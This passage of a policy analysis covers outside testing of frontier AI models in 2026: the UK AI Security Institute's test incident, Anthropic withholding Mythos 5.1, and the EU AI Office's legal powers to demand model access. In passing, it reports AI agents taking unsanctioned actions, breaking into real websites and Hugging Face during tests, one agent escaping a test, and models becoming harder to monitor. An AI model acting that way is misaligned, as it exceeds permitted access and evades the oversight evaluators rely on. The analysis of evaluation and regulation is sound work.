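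These changes address the causes that AISI identified, but tighter network controls could make the tests less realistic. An agent that can't download the tools a criminal would use may score lower than it would in a real attack. AISI could measure the difference by running the same tasks with the tools already installed and comparing the scores.

The incident also gives developers a legitimate reason to set conditions on how evaluators use their models. OpenAI announced that it would review how it handles outside testing, including requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. Irregular had reported a separate incident a few days earlier, in which OpenAI models broke into a real website because the made-up name of the target matched a real address. Conditions on isolation and monitoring are sensible, but a developer could use them to delay or narrow an unwelcome test. Common security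 rules that applied to every tester, including the developers' own staff, would protect evaluators better.

### Mythos 5.1

On 1 September, five weeks after AISI's alert, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a company had kept a major model from AISI before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received access.

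Anthropic hasn't explained the decision. British officials fear that American companies are becoming protectionist to fit in with the Trump administration. Executive Order 14409 gives this explanation some support, because it invites developers to let the US government test a model before other trusted partners get it. Even if AISI counted as one of those partners, it might have to wait up to 30 days. But the order doesn't forbid a company from giving AISI access, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic acted because of it.

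The July incident is another possible reason, since Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions, but again there is no direct evidence. OpenAI's model was also involved, though much less, and OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, at about the time Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

AISI was well placed to test the new model, Mythos 5.1. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI could have run the same attack on Mythos 5.1 and measured the improvement before anyone beyond Anthropic's approved partners depended on the model. Miles Brundage, who led the auditing proposal discussed earlier, called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

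Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects more exclusions, and called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious". McBride argues that the US government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset. From that point of view, foreign institutes' dependence on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. One withheld model is too little evidence for such a broad prediction, and GPT-6 Astra is a counterexample. Whether Anthropic gives AISI its next major model will be a better test.

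Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued instead that an institute that depends on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory. A British law could require a company to have its model tested before selling it in Britain. The law would be less effective if the company could afford not to sell there, because AISI would then still have no model to test.

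## The European Union's legal power to demand access

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had the power to demand documents from developers that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union, test those models, and fine developers that refuse. General-purpose models are those that can do many different tasks, including all the language models discussed so far. By early December, the Commission had sent several rounds of questions but hadn't announced any tests.

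### From documents to a test

The European Commission normally starts by asking for documents. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets it request the documentation that the Act requires a developer to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The Commission must give its reasons, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for the developer, but the developer remains responsible for what they send.

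*Article 92*, from the same edition, lets the AI Office evaluate a model for two reasons. It can check whether a developer is complying with the Act if the developer's answers to its requests don't settle the question. It can also investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm in the EU, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The office doesn't have to request documents before investigating a systemic risk, so in an emergency it could go straight to a test. Either way, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards.

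The Commission can then demand access to the model through an endpoint or other technical means, including source code. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can extend to the weights, the machines that host the model, and the means to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It can include all the access the developer's own employees have. On paper, this is at least as deep as AL3, the highest access level that Charnock and colleagues proposed.

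The Commission's decision must list the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. It can also set minimum speeds, so that a developer can't comply by providing an endpoint too slow to finish a long test. Where the integrity of the test requires it, the Commission can order the developer to switch off any logging of the test, which AISI can only request.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or the Scientific Panel, or by public procurement. When it judges their independence, it has to consider any owners, staff or resources they share with AI developers, and any contracts between them in at least the previous 12 months. This goes further than the AEF-1 checklist, which did not cover an evaluator's job talks with Anthropic. However, the Commission only has to take such ties into account.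 A strict ban on them would have excluded many of the most experienced evaluators, including METR, which has agreements with several developers.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Blocking an evaluation is itself an offence (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026), so the Commission wouldn't also have to prove that the model was dangerous.

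The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a model's risks. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

### The developer's rights

A developer can ask for more time by giving its reasons before a deadline expires. It can also object to an appointed expert who lacks the required independence or expertise.

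Before fining a developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer gets every document the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the rest of the file unredacted, apart from confidential official papers, but can't show it to their client. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each new step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. Time during which the Court of Justice is considering a challenge to the Commission's decision doesn't count.

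These protections apply mainly to fines. The Commission can demand documents and run tests before it opens formal proceedings. It can also keep a model off the market before then if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a violation. This is the closest the EU comes to the FDA's power to withhold approval, but the Commission has to show that something appears to be wrong, whereas under the FDA a drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective.

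### The position in December 2026

The implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. But it did not change the powers over general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Enforcement starts later, in August 2027, for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

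The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU and so dealt with the office directly.

OpenAI and Anthropic faced questions about their agents' break-ins at outside organisations, including Hugging Face. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office then asked in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. The AI Office also asked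 about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

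| Power | Publicly known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information | Requests from 24 August, with follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Evaluate a model | None |
| Demand access to a model | None |
| Order changes, or restrict or withdraw a model | None |
| Fine a developer | None |

Article 92 refers to information gathered through formal requests, so gaps in the companies' formal replies, which are now under assessment, would be enough to justify a compliance test, whereas gaps in their voluntary documents wouldn't have been.

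The Commission had gained some access without these powers. Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* reports that OpenAI was the first to offer its newest model, while Anthropic had met officials several times without making a similar offer. Stan reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before getting it in June. The approaching deadline may have helped, but no public evidence shows this.

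### The AI Office's testing capacity

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is slightly more than CAISI's total staff but far fewer than AISI's. According to Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain said in a report that the AI Office's staffing was inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030.

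The office has also sought outside help, including from METR. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance, covering risks such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Scientific Panel has 60 experts, and that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, advises the office on model testing.

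METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks, which gives a rough idea of the workload. Studies of the same depth on four risks at each of four companies would take 440 person-weeks, or about 12 weeks of work for the whole unit. The unit could perhaps manage that once a year, but not for every major release. The estimate assumes that its staff are as experienced as METR's and have no other work.

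### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

With so few staff, the AI Office will have to leave most testing to developers and the evaluators they engage. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Developers of models with systemic risk who sign its safety and security chapter agree to test their models themselves and to have independent external evaluators test them too.

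The Code allows two exceptions to the outside test. A developer can skip the test if the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable earlier model. It can also skip the test if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint one. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Both exceptions are reasonable, but the developer makes the safety comparison and sets the terms on which it tries to hire an evaluator.

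To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and good information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. These requirements barely address independence. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that the AI Office was still asking experts in June 2026 what to require.

Signatories also promise evaluators adequate access, information and time. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. After release, signatories should give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and a version with the fewest safeguards. But the Code doesn't settle how deep access should go before release.

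The first signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act and find another way to show that it does.

The AI Office may eventually ask for more than short tests. It plans a workshop on embedded evaluators in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks who should qualify, whether these evaluators should see internal-only models and incident records, and on what grounds a developer could redact the evaluators' reports. METR's work at Anthropic raised all of these questions, and the one about redaction is probably the most urgent.

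In the meantime, the developer chooses the evaluator and usually pays, which was also the main weakness of Gujarat's old audits. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups and their supporters complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office could rerun a random sample of the outside tests, though it would need one of the two legal grounds each time. One of these, investigating systemic risk, is broad enough that it might cover such checks.

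### What a legal right leaves unsolved

When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, AISI could not compel access. The AI Office could demand access to a model on the European market and fine the developer for refusing. This power is an advantage, but it only secures the access that AISI starts with when a developer cooperates.

The AI Office's decision must list the components it wants, so the office can't include an internal monitoring system or an unfavourable test that it has never heard of. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. The office can ask broad questions, but it can fine a developer for an incomplete answer only if it notices what is missing. Its new whistleblower channel may help, since an employee told regulators about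 Volkswagen's software.

These powers make it easier to confirm which model the developer has supplied. If the AI Office got the weights, it could run its own copy and compare the answers with those from the public endpoint, as researchers have done with Llama. Once the model was on sale, the comparison would show whether customers were getting the model that the office had tested. Before release, the office would still have to trust that it had the right weights, or inspect the developer's machines. In September the Commission declined to comment on which model versions were available in the EU, Cornelißen reports, so the public can't yet tell how closely the Commission tracks them.

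Even with access to the weights, an evaluator still has to work out how to build a good harness and how to deal with evaluation awareness. The process is also slow. Fifteen weeks after its first requests, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic had released at least one new model by then.

### Trade secrets, cost and unreleased models

A developer that hands over weights and source code risks theft and leaks. The Commission's rules bind its experts to confidentiality and require the Commission to assess their security before appointing them. Tlaie and Farrell argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) that evaluators need to see inside models, and they discuss how evaluators can do so securely. The Commission could also work on the developer's machines, but it would then have no copy of its own to compare with the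 public model.

If the Commission used Anthropic's documents in a case against OpenAI, outside lawyers and experts working for OpenAI could normally read them in full in the case file. They would have to keep the contents from OpenAI, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances. Still, a developer might prefer to show its most sensitive records to officials on its own premises rather than send copies.

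Switching off logging could also stop the developer from noticing that an agent has escaped from the test, as one did at AISI in July. The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging only as far as the test needs, so the Commission should have its own monitoring in place first.

Cost is a weaker objection, because the access has to suit the purpose of the test and the toughest duties apply only to the most advanced models, whose developers can mostly afford them. Setting up a special version of a model and serving it quickly takes engineers and computing power, which could burden a small company, but the Code lets smaller companies ask the AI Office for help.

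The hardest objection to answer is that the Act may not cover models that aren't yet on the market. It exempts research, and the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the Act covers those break-ins. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The implementing regulation partly supports a broad reading because it allows the Commission to prevent a model from reaching the market, which would make little sense if the Commission's powers began only at release. But a regulation about procedure can't extend the Act, so the courts may have to decide. A developer could also use a powerful model internally without ever offering it in the EU, and the AI Office might then have no right to test it.
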